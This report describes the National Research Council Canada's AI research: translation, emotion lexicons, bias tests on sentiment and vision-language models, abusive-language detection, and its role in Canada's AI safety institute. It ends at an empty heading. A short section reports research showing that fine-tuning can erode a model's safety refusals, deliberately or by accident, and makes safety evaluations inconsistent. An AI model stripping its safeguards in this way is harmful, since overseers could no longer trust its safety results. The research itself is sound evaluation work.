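# National Research Council Canada and its research role in the Canadian AI Safety Institute

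## The National Research Council and its language technology research

The National Research Council of Canada (NRC) is the Canadian federal government's research agency. It dates from 1916, runs laboratories in fields such as aerospace, building construction and astronomy, and helps fund research by smaller companies. Since November 2024 it has also carried out part of the research of the Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI), which the government launched to study the risks of advanced AI. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), a federal department, houses and leads CAISI. The NRC does the research that the government directs, and CIFAR, a research organization outside government, funds projects that other scientists propose. The NRC had been doing AI research for about three decades before it took on this work. Much of its reputation in the field comes from its language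 research on translating text and identifying the feelings or opinions a text expresses.

The NRC is legally a departmental corporation, a part of government with its own founding statute. It reports to Parliament through the Minister of Industry, Mélanie Joly. Its president, Mitch Davies, runs the agency, and its council advises the president and reviews the agency's performance. The NRC spent $1.708 billion in 2024–25 and had about 4,505 staff (National Research Council of Canada, *2024–25 Departmental Results Report*, 2025). In its departmental plan, it expects to spend $1.915 billion in 2026–27 and employ the equivalent of 4,395 full-time staff, after the first of the cuts planned up to 2028–29 (National Research Council of Canada, 2026). Part of the increase in spending is temporary money for defence research, and part goes to companies.

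The NRC supports companies through the Industrial Research Assistance Program (IRAP), which gives small and medium-sized firms advice and funding. IRAP supports close to 10,000 businesses a year, Davies told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Science and Research in June 2026 (*Evidence*, 2026). These firms do the research themselves, while the NRC's own research centres employ scientists who publish papers, file patents and take on contracts for other departments. Official documents can credit "the NRC" with AI work done by either the firms or its own scientists, but a grant to a start-up is little evidence of what the agency's scientists know.

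### The Digital Technologies Research Centre

Most of the NRC's AI scientists work in its Digital Technologies Research Centre. The language researchers among them once belonged to the NRC's Institute for Information Technology. In 2012 the agency set up a larger unit, the Information and Communication Technologies Portfolio, to help Canadian industry bring these technologies to market. It split that unit in two in October 2017, according to the National Research Council of Canada's *Evaluation of NRC's Digital Technologies Research Centre* (2018). Electronics and photonics went to one new centre, and eight teams working on software, data, images and text became the Digital Technologies Research Centre.

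The National Research Council of Canada's *Evaluation of the Digital Technologies Research Centre* (2025) omits the software development team from the list and adds teams for cybersecurity and for cryptography and quantum computing. Two teams work on language. The multilingual text processing team works on translation and related tools, and the text analytics team works on extracting facts, opinions and emotions from writing. The remaining teams study computer vision, human-computer interaction, scientific data mining, complex systems and general data analysis.

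The centre is small. It had 183 people in March 2024, including students and a few volunteers, and its expenses of $22.8 million in 2023–24 were about 1.5 percent of the NRC's spending that year. Other federal departments supplied 92 percent of its revenue over the evaluation period, 2017–18 to 2023–24, so a good deal of its applied work is for government. The language teams have the centre's strongest citation record. On an index where 1.00 is the world average for comparable publications, text analytics scored 3.57 and multilingual text processing 1.93, against 1.48 for the centre as a whole. A few highly cited papers can raise such an average considerably. About a tenth of the text analytics team's publications ranked among the world's top 5 percent by citations, twice the share expected by chance.

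### Machine translation

The NRC's first widely used language system was Portage, a statistical machine translation program. Such systems learn from large collections of documents paired with their human translations. They estimate which phrases in one language tend to correspond to which phrases in the other, then assemble a new translation from likely pairs, using a separate model of the target language to favour word sequences that read naturally. The Canadian government produces a great deal of suitable text because it publishes in both English and French.

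Portage did well in evaluations run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and the NRC licensed it to translation firms and public bodies. The 2018 evaluation contains some evidence of its effect on users. One of Canada's largest translation companies had used it since 2006 and estimated that it raised the productivity of 75 translators by 15 to 20 percent, the equivalent of hiring 11 more. The Courts Administration Service, which supports federal courts, reported a 40 percent gain and projected a return of $2.4 million over five years on a $0.2 million contract. In a small independent study, student translators also gained about 40 percent, though the program helped students more than experts. Two of these three figures are clients' internal estimates, so they are decent evidence that people found Portage useful but weaker evidence of how much time it saved.

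Neural networks have since displaced this generation of systems. NRC researcher Cyril Goutte and colleagues described the improvement as tremendous and asked whether anyone could still tell machine translations from human ones. They trained 18 classifiers on the output of four neural systems, including Google Translate and DeepL. The best classifiers were right about 85 percent of the time on familiar kinds of text and 75 percent on unfamiliar kinds, and they did better when given the original as well as the translation. The team's own translation work also moved to neural networks. The NRC's profile of researcher Samuel Larkin includes a project with the House of Commons on handling formatting marks in neural translation.

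The NRC has built teaching tools for Indigenous languages in Canada, most of which lack large collections of translated text. In 2017 its researchers began working with an Indigenous educator on a verb conjugator, a program that generates the many forms a verb can take. They have since worked with communities to produce conjugators for six languages, including Kanyen'kéha (Mohawk), Michif and Mi'kmaq. Users then asked for help with pronunciation, which led to prototype speech synthesizers for three languages. Teachers and students were using four of the six conjugators by spring 2024, according to the 2025 evaluation.

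### Sentiment, stance and emotion in tweets

The text analytics team became known through shared tasks, public contests in which research groups run their systems on the same data and organizers score them the same way. SemEval is the main series of shared tasks on meaning in language. In 2013 it included a task on sentiment in Twitter posts and text messages. The organizers explained in *SemEval-2013 Task 2* (posted in 2019) that researchers had little labelled data for such short, informal writing. In one part of the task, systems classified whole messages as positive, negative or neutral, and in the other they classified words or phrases within messages.

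The NRC entered as NRC-Canada and came first on tweets in both parts, in a field of 44 teams. *NRC-Canada* (Mohammad, Kiritchenko and Zhu, 2013) describes the system. It used a support vector machine, a standard learning method that finds a boundary between classes of examples. Nearly all the ingenuity was in the features, the measurements that turned each tweet into numbers. The system recorded which sequences of one to four words and three to five characters a tweet contained. It counted hashtags, words in capitals, parts of speech, emoticons, runs of exclamation marks and stretched words such as "soooo". It also marked every word between a negation and the next punctuation mark, so that "perfect" after "not" became a different feature from "perfect" alone.

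The remaining features came from lexicons, lists of words with a score or label for each. Three were lists that people had compiled by hand, including the NRC's own Emotion Lexicon. The team generated two more from tweets. For the first it collected 775,000 tweets carrying hashtags such as #good or #terrible and treated the hashtag as a label for the whole tweet. Each word *w* then received the score

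score(*w*) = PMI(*w*, positive) − PMI(*w*, negative),

where PMI, or pointwise mutual information, measures how much more often two things occur together than chance would predict. Suppose the positive and negative tweets are equally numerous and a word turns up three times as often in the positive ones. With logarithms to base 2, its score is log₂ 3, or about 1.6. A word that favours neither side scores zero. The second list came from 1.6 million tweets in the same way, with happy and sad emoticons in place of hashtags. Neither list needed anyone to judge a single word.

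On whole tweets the system reached an F-score of 69.02, a measure out of 100 that rewards a system for finding the positive and negative messages and penalizes it for false alarms. A version that looked only at single words scored 39.61. Mohammad and colleagues then removed one group of features at a time and ran the system again:

| Features removed | F-score, tweets | F-score, text messages |
|---|---|---|
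| None | 69.02 | 68.46 |
| All five lexicons | 60.42 | 59.73 |
| Only the three hand-made lexicons | 67.45 | 65.64 |
| Only the two automatic lexicons | 63.78 | 67.12 |
| Word and character sequences | 61.77 | 67.27 |
| Negation marking | 67.20 | 66.22 |

The lexicons together added 8.60 points on tweets, more than any other feature. Removing only the automatic lists lowered the score by 5.24 points, and removing only the hand-made ones lowered it by 1.57. These drops total less than 8.60, so each kind of list partly made up for the loss of the other. On text messages, the hand-made lists mattered more, and removing the hashtag lexicon raised the score to 70.28. A list learned from Twitter did not transfer cleanly even to another kind of short message. The system still came first on whole text messages and second, 0.39 points behind the winner, on phrases within them.

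NRC researchers later organized shared tasks themselves. Their 2016 SemEval task was on stance detection, in which a system had to decide whether the writer of a tweet was for or against a given target, such as Hillary Clinton or the legalization of abortion. A tweet's stance can be the opposite of its sentiment, since an angry tweet about one politician may express support for a rival. In 2018 they led a task on affect, in which systems rated how strongly tweets in English, Arabic and Spanish conveyed anger, fear, joy or sadness. They also used the entries to that task to test for race and gender bias in sentiment systems.

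### The emotion lexicons and best-worst scaling

The hand-made lists have outlasted the contest systems. Saif Mohammad and Peter Turney built the NRC Emotion Lexicon by asking people short questions on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid online tasks. It covers 14,182 words and about 25,000 word senses, according to the National Research Council of Canada's *Accessing the NRC Emotion and Sentiment Lexicons*. Each word is marked yes or no for eight emotions (anger, fear, anticipation, trust, surprise, sadness, joy and disgust) and for positive and negative sentiment. The first version dates from 2010, and Mohammad (2012) offered it to other researchers in *NRC word-emotion association lexicon*, a June 2012 post to a linguistics mailing list.

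Yes-or-no labels cannot show that "furious" is angrier than "annoyed", so the NRC adopted a scheme from psychology that rates a word's feeling on three scales: valence (unpleasant to pleasant), arousal (calm to excited) and dominance (weak to powerful). "Banquet" has higher valence than "funeral", and "nervous" has higher arousal than "lazy". The NRC Valence, Arousal and Dominance (VAD) Lexicon appeared in 2018 with about 20,000 words. Earlier lists had relied on rating scales, typically from 1 to 9, which people use inconsistently, so one person may give a word a 7 and another a 5 even if they feel the same about it. *Obtaining Reliable Human Ratings of Valence, Arousal, and Dominance* (Mohammad, 2018) describes asking people to compare words instead and reports much more reliable scores than those in existing lists.

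Comparing words two at a time is easy for the judge but impractical for a long list, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of words. A list of 20,000 words makes about 200 million pairs. Mohammad (2026) discusses this problem again in a recent talk. Best-worst scaling reduces the number of judgments by showing four words at once and asking the judge to pick the highest and lowest on the scale in question. If A is highest and D is lowest, those two choices settle five of the six pairs, leaving only B against C. Showing each of 20,000 words in eight sets takes 40,000 sets.

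A word's score is the share of judgments in which it is picked as the most positive minus the share in which it is picked as the least positive. If a word appears in 8 sets, each judged once, and judges pick it as the most positive 5 times and the least positive once, its score is (5 − 1) / 8 = 0.5. Scores run from −1, for a word always picked as the least positive, to 1, for one always picked as the most positive. The 2018 lexicon uses a range of 0 to 1, so 0.5 would become 0.75.

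A second edition followed in March 2025, with 55,001 entries, of which 10,073 are phrases of more than one word. Mohammad (2025), in *NRC VAD Lexicon v2*, had people rate each new term on a seven-point scale from −3 to 3 instead of using best-worst scaling. Each new term's score is its average rating, rescaled to run from −1 to 1. The NRC sought nine ratings per term, mixed in control questions with known answers, and discarded all ratings from anyone who got more than a fifth of those questions wrong. To check reliability, Mohammad randomly split the ratings for each term into two halves, scored the halves separately and compared the results, repeating this 1,000 times. The average correlation between the halves was 0.99 for valence, 0.98 for arousal and 0.96 for dominance.

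Those figures are high, so another group of similar raters would probably give similar answers. They do not show whether the old and new entries are comparable. The 2018 words have best-worst scores, which place each word relative to the others on the list, whereas the 2025 phrases have ratings on a scale with a fixed neutral point.

### Reuse, limits and the arrival of large language models

Other researchers have used both lists heavily. By the end of 2017, the paper introducing the Emotion Lexicon had 173 citations, the most of any publication by the centre's researchers in the 2018 evaluation and about 36 times the world average for comparable papers. Researchers have also used the VAD Lexicon outside text analysis. *Music and art* (2025) uses it in a study of how people match pieces of music with paintings, and *Dimensional Distribution Emotion State* (2026) uses it in work on the emotions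 that images convey.

*Language-based Valence and Arousal Expressions between the United States and China* (2024) compared posts on Twitter with posts on Weibo, a Chinese platform, by averaging the scores of the words in each post. It scored the Chinese posts with a translated list. The NRC provides translations into more than 100 languages. On the lexicon's home page, *The NRC Valence, Arousal, and Dominance (NRC-VAD) Lexicon*, Mohammad (2018) explains that they come from Google Translate and may contain errors. Each translated word keeps its English score, on the reasoning that most such associations are stable across languages. Researchers therefore don't have to match two separately built lists, but the comparison can detect only differences in which words people choose, not differences in how Chinese speakers feel about those words.

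Mohammad acknowledges such limits and had already published a paper on them, *Practical and Ethical Considerations in the Effective use of Emotion and Sentiment Lexicons* (2020). About 95 percent of the raters for the second edition lived in the United States, and Mechanical Turk workers are not representative even of Americans. The instructions asked for the answer most English speakers would give, which may reduce the effect of personal prejudices but will not remove shared ones. Raters also judged each word alone, in its most common sense, although a generally pleasant word like "positive" is often unwelcome in a medical report. Mohammad therefore advises against drawing conclusions about any single sentence and recommends comparisons over thousands of words, such as this year's posts against last year's. Even these comparisons describe the words people used, not necessarily what they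 felt.

*Ousiometrics* (2021) raised a more basic objection to the three scales. It used the NRC's scores to argue that valence, arousal and dominance are not independent, and proposed power, danger and structure as a better set. If that is right, a study that reports separate effects on valence and dominance may be counting one effect twice. The objection does not apply to the ratings themselves, since the argument depends on them.

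Large language models have changed the purpose of this work. The 2013 system needed hand-written rules for negation and five word lists to reach its score. A current model processes each word in context and can label a tweet's sentiment from a plain instruction, so nobody would now build a lexicon mainly to win such a contest. Models can also produce the lists. *Using large language models to estimate features of multi-word expressions* (2024) chose the best instructions by using human ratings of 13,914 single words, then used ChatGPT-4o to estimate the valence and arousal of phrases.

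The human lists are still useful for that last step. *Machine individuality* (2026) gave language models 14 word-rating tasks to find out whether their answers differ in any real way. Its human norms for valence were all 19,971 valence scores in the 2018 VAD Lexicon, which had earlier helped programs estimate human feeling. These norms are an imperfect benchmark because the scores have been free to download for years. They may have been in a model's training data, so its agreement with the human raters could partly reflect memorization.

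## Research on bias, abusive language and ethics in AI systems

In 2018 NRC researchers began testing language systems for bias as well as accuracy, starting with the systems entered in a SemEval contest they organized on emotion in tweets. Each team had to score a set of tweets, which decided the ranking, and a second set of sentences, which the organizers described only as a test set of unknown origin. After the contest, the organizers told the teams that the second set was meant to detect race and gender bias.

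### The Equity Evaluation Corpus

Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2018), in *Examining Gender and Race Bias in Two Hundred Sentiment Analysis Systems*, call the second set the Equity Evaluation Corpus and generated its 8,640 sentences from 11 templates. Seven templates have gaps for a person and an emotion word. The person can be any of 20 first names common among African Americans, 20 common among European Americans, or 20 phrases such as "my mom" and "my dad". With 20 emotion words for each template, these seven produce 8,400 sentences (60 × 20 × 7). The other four templates, such as "I saw … in the market", express no emotion and produce the remaining 240.

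One pair of sentences is "The conversation with my mom was heartbreaking" and the same sentence with "my dad". A system that scores sadness from 0 to 1 should give both the same score. If it gives 0.70 to the first and 0.67 to the second, the difference could be due to chance, so Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared 1,584 pairs of scores for gender to see whether one gender consistently scored higher. For race, they compared the average score across all the African American names with the average across all the European American names, 144 times per system. They ran 438 significance tests in all and, to avoid false positives, counted a difference only if its p-value was below 0.05/438, or about 0.0001.

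Fifty teams had sent in 219 submissions across five tasks. Of these, 167 (76 percent) consistently gave higher scores to one gender and 186 (85 percent) to one race. The table shows how many submissions leaned each way:

| Task | Women higher | Men higher | No significant gender gap | African American names higher | European American names higher | No significant race gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
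| Anger | 21 | 13 | 12 | 28 | 7 | 11 |
| Fear | 12 | 23 | 11 | 29 | 12 | 5 |
| Joy | 25 | 8 | 12 | 7 | 30 | 8 |
| Sadness | 18 | 16 | 12 | 35 | 5 | 6 |
| Valence | 22 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 29 | 3 |

In line with a common stereotype, most systems rated sentences with African American names as angrier, more fearful and sadder, and sentences with European American names as more joyful and positive. The gaps were mostly small. Among systems with a significant bias, the average gap was at most 0.03, or 3 percent of the scale, though one gender pair differed by 0.34. Kiritchenko and Mohammad leave open whether a gap of 3 percent matters, which depends on how the score is used. They also point out that they changed only one word, while a longer text may contain several gendered words.

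A submission with no significant gender gap was not necessarily fair. On anger, submissions without a significant gap had larger average differences in both directions, about 0.04, than submissions with one, but these differences cancelled out. Most of these submissions also ranked poorly on the real tweets, so bias was more common among the more accurate systems.

The study could not establish where the bias came from. A baseline system trained only on the contest's labelled tweets showed a small bias, so the training data was one source. Many teams also used word lists, often the NRC's own emotion and sentiment lexicons, but Kiritchenko and Mohammad did not measure how much those lists contributed.

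The survey *Beneath the Tip of the Iceberg* (2020) calls the corpus a good step but notes that it covers only gender and race. The emotion words in the sentences also affect the results. On the neutral sentences alone, only 29 of the 219 submissions showed a significant gender gap, although this is partly because each system had only 44 comparisons instead of 1,584.

A newer objection concerns the common practice of looking for stereotypes in a language model by checking which sentence in a single pair it rates as more probable. Stepanova, Titov and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Minimal Pair*, tried this with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. The model rated "good at math" as more probable after "Girls" than after "Boys", by 0.33 on a logarithmic scale, which looks like a bias in favour of girls. But it also rated "bad at math" as more probable after "Girls", by 0.48. The difference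 between the two gaps (0.48 − 0.33 = 0.15) is a slight lean towards the stereotype that boys are better at math. Across the models and languages tested, 17 to 30 percent of stereotypes produced contradictions of this kind.

The Equity Evaluation Corpus tests emotion scores rather than sentence probabilities, but a similar doubt applies to some of its gender results. For both anger and joy, submissions that scored women higher than men outnumbered those that did the opposite, so some systems may have raised any emotion score when a sentence contained a female word. This explanation fits the race results less well, because the direction of the difference reversed between sadness and joy.

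### Implicit abuse and new topics

Online platforms use classifiers to find abusive posts, and these classifiers must recognize new insults that arise from current events. In *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors*, Nejadgholi, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2022) tested whether classifiers trained on older data could recognize the anti-Asian abuse that spread during the COVID-19 pandemic. They called an abusive post explicit if it contained profanity, an insult or rudeness that a reader could recognize without knowing about the pandemic, and implicit otherwise. For example, "It is not covid 19 but wuhanvirus" contains no swear word, and its hostility depends on the context.

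The team trained one classifier on Wikipedia comments and another on general Twitter posts, both from before the pandemic, then ran them on two collections of pandemic tweets. The team labelled 85 percent of the abusive tweets in one collection as explicit, compared with 8 percent in the other. The Wikipedia classifier reached an F-score of 0.69 out of 1 on the collection where the abuse was mostly explicit, but only 0.27 on the one where it was mostly implicit.

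Vocabulary was part of the problem. Nejadgholi and colleagues listed the 100 most frequent words in the abusive posts of each dataset. The two pandemic collections had 50 words in common, about a third of them related to COVID-19. The Wikipedia comments and the mostly implicit tweets shared just 15, all ordinary words such as "people" and "need". The older classifiers could still rely on profanity in explicit posts about a new subject, but implicit posts contained neither the swear words nor the topic words they had learned.

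To see what a classifier responds to, the team adapted a method from computer vision, where researchers had used it to check whether an image classifier associates stripes with zebras. A text classifier first turns a post into a long list of numbers, its internal representation, and then computes an abuse score from them. The researchers collected 100 posts that expressed one concept, such as explicit anti-Asian abuse, and averaged the representations of five at a time. Each average is a concept activation vector, a direction in the classifier's internal space that stands for the concept. They then took 2,000 random tweets and calculated whether a tiny step in that direction would raise each tweet's abuse score. For a tweet with representation *r* and a concept vector *v*, the sensitivity is

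*S* = ∇*h*(*r*) · *v*,

where *h* is the function that produces the abuse score and ∇*h*(*r*) describes how that score changes as each number in *r* changes. The result for the concept is the share of tweets for which *S* is above zero, averaged over 1,000 such vectors. A result near 1 means that the classifier treats the concept as a sign of abuse.

| Classifier's training data | F-score, mostly explicit tweets | F-score, mostly implicit tweets | Response to explicit anti-Asian abuse | Response to implicit anti-Asian abuse |
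|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| General Twitter posts | 0.65 | 0.29 | 0.92 | 0.00 |
| Mostly implicit pandemic tweets | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.87 |

The concept results agree with the F-scores, and the method needed only 100 examples per concept instead of a large labelled test set. A zero is harder to interpret than a high score because the concept may have been missing from the training data, the classifier may have given it no weight even though it was there, or the chosen examples may have had too little in common. The classifier trained on pandemic tweets also scored 0.00 for general hate speech aimed at other groups, so replacing an old classifier with a specialized one would have created a new blind spot.

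Nejadgholi and colleagues used the same idea to choose new training examples. They mixed each candidate post with two explicitly abusive ones and recalculated the concept's score. If the score stayed near 1, the candidate was probably explicit and would add little to the classifier's training. If it fell, the candidate was less explicit and more useful. Adding the 3,000 lowest-scoring posts to the Wikipedia data raised the F-score on the mostly implicit tweets from 0.27 to 0.61, while performance on Wikipedia comments stayed at 0.82. Adding all 16,000 available posts raised the F-score on the tweets only to 0.58 and lowered the Wikipedia result to 0.78. The usual method, adding the posts about which the classifier is least confident, reached 0.54 at best. The team used the test results to choose how many posts to add for both methods, so these gains are probably somewhat optimistic.

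### Bias in models that read or generate images

Fraser and Kiritchenko later applied the idea of matched pairs to vision-language models, which answer questions about images in text. In *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024), they used the image generator Midjourney to make their pictures, because two real photographs of a man and a woman at work differ in many ways besides gender. For each of 50 scenes, they made four nearly identical images, showing a Black man, a Black woman, a white man and a white woman. They then put questions about the images to four research models from 2023: LLaVA, mPLUG-Owl, InstructBLIP and miniGPT-4.

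Twenty scenes showed someone whose job was unclear, such as a person in hospital scrubs. The researchers asked each model to choose between a job held mostly by men and one held mostly by women, for instance doctor or nurse. They scored the male-dominated job as 1, the female-dominated job as −1 and a refusal or any other answer as 0, then averaged 120 answers for each gender. All four models linked male-dominated jobs with men significantly more than with women. The models tended to identify a person wearing a headset as a system administrator if male and a receptionist if female.

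Another 20 scenes showed everyday activities such as cooking, with five questions about social status. Three models gave white people higher status on average, and the difference was significant for two. All four models more often placed white people in the suburbs and Black people in the inner city, but differences were small and mixed on questions about education or who was the boss.

The last ten scenes could be read as innocent or criminal. For example, a person opening a window could be a homeowner or a burglar. Direct questions revealed no significant racial difference in any model, but open-ended requests brought out differences. When Fraser and Kiritchenko asked for descriptions and stories about a person in an orange prison jumpsuit, all four models used words about crime or prison for the Black man, three did so for the white man, and none did for the white woman. One model wrote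 that her orange suit made her feel like a hard worker. The pattern was not uniform. For a person in a ski mask, miniGPT-4 described only the white man as a criminal.

These results come from just 200 images. Each model gave 60 answers per race to the direct crime questions, including three repeats of every question, so finding no difference is weak evidence that none exists. Fraser and Kiritchenko acknowledge that small differences in the background may also have affected the answers, but add that a model whose bias depends on such trivial details would itself be a problem. The examples from the stories show what a model can produce, but a reader cannot tell from them how often it would do so.

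An unbiased answer was also harder to define for the stories than for labels such as "doctor" or "nurse", which race should not affect. In LLaVA's stories, a Black runner grew up in a low-income neighbourhood, while a white runner had successful parents and went to a private school. Ignoring race altogether could hide real discrimination, but giving every Black character a story of hardship repeats a stereotype. Fraser and Kiritchenko conclude that the right balance depends on how people use the model, and they doubt that an invented person's story has the value of a real one.

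In an earlier study, *A Friendly Face*, Fraser, Kiritchenko and Nejadgholi (2023) examined how image generators depict people described with different adjectives. In October 2022 they gave DALL-E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion prompts of the form "portrait of a friendly person", using 32 adjectives from a psychological model of stereotypes. They made 12 images for each adjective and 24 with no adjective, or 408 per system. The three researchers then labelled each image for apparent gender, skin colour and age.

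Midjourney, DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion all tended to produce darker-skinned men for the word "poor", but few other patterns held in all three systems. Midjourney produced more men for words such as "dominating" and more women for words such as "powerless", while DALL-E 2 showed no significant gender difference of this kind and produced mostly men whatever the adjective. Some results contradicted the researchers' predictions. For example, DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion linked "threatening" with lighter skin. The three researchers called the findings preliminary because they had 12 images per adjective and agreed only moderately on skin colour.

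Fraser and Kiritchenko then worked with Phillip Howard and Anahita Bhiwandiwalla on a larger test of vision-language models. *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals* (2024) uses open-ended prompts with matched images from the existing SocialCounterfactuals collection. It also includes commercial models, which the 200-image study left out.

### Safety after fine-tuning

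By 2025 the same group was studying whether safety training still works after users fine-tune a model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples, for instance to make it better at answering legal questions. Fine-tuning can make a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests, even if none of the new examples is harmful. A developer may therefore release a less safe model without knowing it, and an attacker can do so on purpose.

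Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, examined how reliably researchers can measure the loss of safety caused by fine-tuning. They found that safety test results varied surprisingly widely after seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning procedure. Language models also generate text partly at random, which adds to the variation. When results vary this much, a single run cannot show that a model is safe, and a difference between two models tested once each may be noise.

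### Ethics sheets

All of these studies test existing systems. Mohammad (2021), in *Ethics Sheets for AI Tasks*, proposed a document for an earlier stage, when a team is deciding whether to automate a task at all. An ethics sheet covers a whole task, such as machine translation or detecting personality from writing. It explains how the sheet came about, defines the task and sets out its benefits. The main part discusses the ethical choices, the trade-offs between them and ways to reduce harm. Mohammad's template lists 50 points to consider: 10 on task design, 13 on data, 8 on method, 10 on impact and evaluation, and 9 on privacy and social groups.

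Datasheets and model cards are better known than ethics sheets but narrower. A datasheet describes one dataset, including its contents and intended uses, and a model card describes one model and how well it performs in different settings. Teams normally write these documents after finishing the work, when they have a reason to present it favourably. An ethics sheet draws on the wider literature, and a team can read it before building anything and may decide not to go ahead.

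The worked example, Mohammad's *Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis* (2021), begins by separating tasks that developers often confuse. Given a tweet by Sara, a system might try to estimate what she feels, what she wants to convey, or what a reader thinks she feels. If other people label the training tweets, the system learns to estimate what readers think the writer feels. If the developers keep only the majority label, it learns what most of the labellers perceived. A company that sells the result as a reading of Sara's feelings is therefore misdescribing what the system does.

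Mohammad argues that no machine can determine a person's true emotional state, though one can sometimes infer a small part of it well enough to be useful. There is little credible evidence that facial expressions reveal inner feelings, and the evidence for language is stronger. Mohammad's examples of inappropriate use include airport systems that judge from a face whether a traveller is dangerous, and an insurer raising someone's premium because software has inferred a mental health condition from social media posts. Tracking trends across thousands of posts is more defensible because individual errors matter less, but it still raises privacy and surveillance problems.

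Developers are not required to read ethics sheets, and one of the 50 points is a warning against using ethics documents for show. The conflict of interest in model cards also remains. Mohammad suggests that researchers already working on a task are well placed to write its sheet, and he wrote the emotion recognition sheet after building the NRC's emotion lexicons. To address this, he proposes that each task have several sheets written by different groups, including the people the technology affects.

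### Indigenous languages and control of data

The template also includes participatory design, in which the people affected by a system help shape it. The NRC's Indigenous Languages Technology project has used this approach for its verb conjugators and speech synthesizers.

In *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), the federal government promises to support Indigenous-led AI work on language and culture. It treats the NRC project as something to build on, naming it alongside the Indigenous Languages Program at Canadian Heritage, a federal department, and First Languages AI Reality at Mila, the Montreal AI institute.

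Control of the data matters more for speech synthesis than for grammar tools because a programmer can write a conjugator's rules by hand, but a synthesizer has to learn from recordings of speakers. Anyone who holds those recordings could train another system on them. The strategy includes a promise to help Indigenous peoples decide for themselves how to build and use AI in their communities, and a proposal for shared training standards for Indigenous data. Its passage on Indigenous leadership does not specify who owns the recordings or who may reuse them.

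## How the National Research Council was given part of Canada's AI safety research

While NRC researchers were studying bias in language systems, the federal government was building its first national AI strategy around other organizations. It announced the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy in the 2017 budget and chose CIFAR to run it. According to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2022), CIFAR received $125 million, all of the first phase's funding. The strategy aimed to attract, keep and train AI researchers and was centred on three institutes: Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montreal and the Vector Institute in Toronto.

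A second phase began in 2021, with $443.8 million for the years to 2031. Of this, $208 million was for CIFAR, $125 million for five industry-led groups called Global Innovation Clusters, and $60 million for the three institutes. Most of the rest was for computing and technical standards. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (2025) does not name the NRC as a delivery partner, and lists the agency's programs in an appendix on other federal AI work. Some people told the evaluators that the strategy was poorly coordinated with these other programs, including the NRC's, and that this could lead to duplicated work. The NRC was indirectly linked to the strategy because one of its programs supported the cluster Scale AI.

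Much of CIFAR's money funds the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, which help universities and institutes pay for professors and their labs. In *Canada's AI research program names final batch of professors*, Hemmadi (2026) counted 143 chairs in May 2026, just before the government updated the strategy. McLauchlan (2026) reported in *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* that the new version, published in June, commits a combined total of more than $200 million to the three institutes and CAISI.

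When the government decided to fund AI safety research in 2024, it could therefore call on both CIFAR, which had years of experience choosing and funding university scientists, and the NRC, which had its own scientists and laboratories.

### The NRC's applied AI programs

The NRC's main AI programs in these years were for science and industry. Several belonged to its Collaborative Science, Technology and Innovation Program, which began in 2018–19 with $150 million over five years. The program pays outside researchers, mostly at universities, to work with NRC scientists. Federal rules require the office that awards such money to be separate from the people who work with the recipients. The NRC therefore set up a National Program Office to handle the payments, as the National Research Council of Canada's *Evaluation of the Collaborative Science, Technology and Innovation Program 2023-24* (2023)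 explains.

The program includes Challenge programs, which each focus on one theme, usually for seven years, and Cluster Support programs, which serve the goals of the Global Innovation Clusters. Both kinds draw on shared funds, so most of the budgets below cover several programs together.

| Program | Dates | Budget | Concrete result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI for Design | Launched in 2019–20 | Part of $24 million a year in grants and contributions for all Challenge programs | A generative AI model for new perovskites, a family of crystals with uses in clean technology, published in *Nature* |
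| AI work linked to Pandemic Response | Two-year program launched in 2020–21 | Part of $45 million in new NRC pandemic funding | New molecules for drug development |
| AI for Logistics | Fall 2019 to 2026 | Part of $32 million in grants and contributions for all Cluster Support programs up to early 2023 | Technologies that could make regional ground freight at least 10 percent more efficient |
| University of Waterloo collaboration centre | Running in 2024–25 | Not available | Five new projects on AI, cybersecurity and health care, chosen through a national call |

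AI for Design had 32 projects by 2023, and 95 percent of its outside collaborators were academics. One of its projects cost $2.5 million over three years, according to the Canadian Science Policy Centre's *Collaborative R&D key to addressing challenges*. Besides the perovskite model, its researchers published a way to map possible designs for the part that connects an optical chip to a fibre. The NRC's work on AI and photonics has since led to a start-up.

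The pandemic result is harder to assess. The $45 million reported in Research Money's *Pandemic Response Challenge Program* also paid for a second program and laboratory upgrades, and the 26 Pandemic Response projects covered public health in general. The molecules came from AI for Design. Its researchers predicted the properties of possible drugs using graph neural networks, which represent a molecule as atoms joined by bonds. The National Research Council of Canada's *Challenge accepted* credits this approach with finding new molecules during the search for a COVID-19 vaccine, but it does not name them or report any trials.

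AI for Logistics ran more than 30 projects, on subjects ranging from sea-ice forecasts to ransomware, and helped train at least 119 students and postdoctoral fellows. According to the National Research Council of Canada (NRC), the 10 percent gain is an estimate of what companies could achieve if they used the technologies well, not a measured saving. The program provides research expertise to support Scale AI. The OECD's *Scale AI Supercluster (Supply Chains and Logistics Excellence AI)* (2026) describes Scale AI as an industry-led non-profit that began in 2018 as one of five "superclusters" and gives grants to groups of companies. Scale AI has its own agreement with Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, worth $283.6 million from 2018 to 2028, so this money should not count as NRC spending.

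None of these was an AI safety program, although some of their projects addressed closely related problems. One AI for Design project that began in 2024–25 aims to reduce stereotypes and gender bias in AI for scientific design, and several logistics projects dealt with cyberattacks on vehicles and supply chains. The NRC was better qualified for safety research by its studies of bias and abusive language and its experience advising other departments. Its researchers had helped the Treasury Board Secretariat, which sets rules for the public service, renew the federal directive on automated decisions and write a guide to generative AI.

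### The 2024 budget and the launch of CAISI

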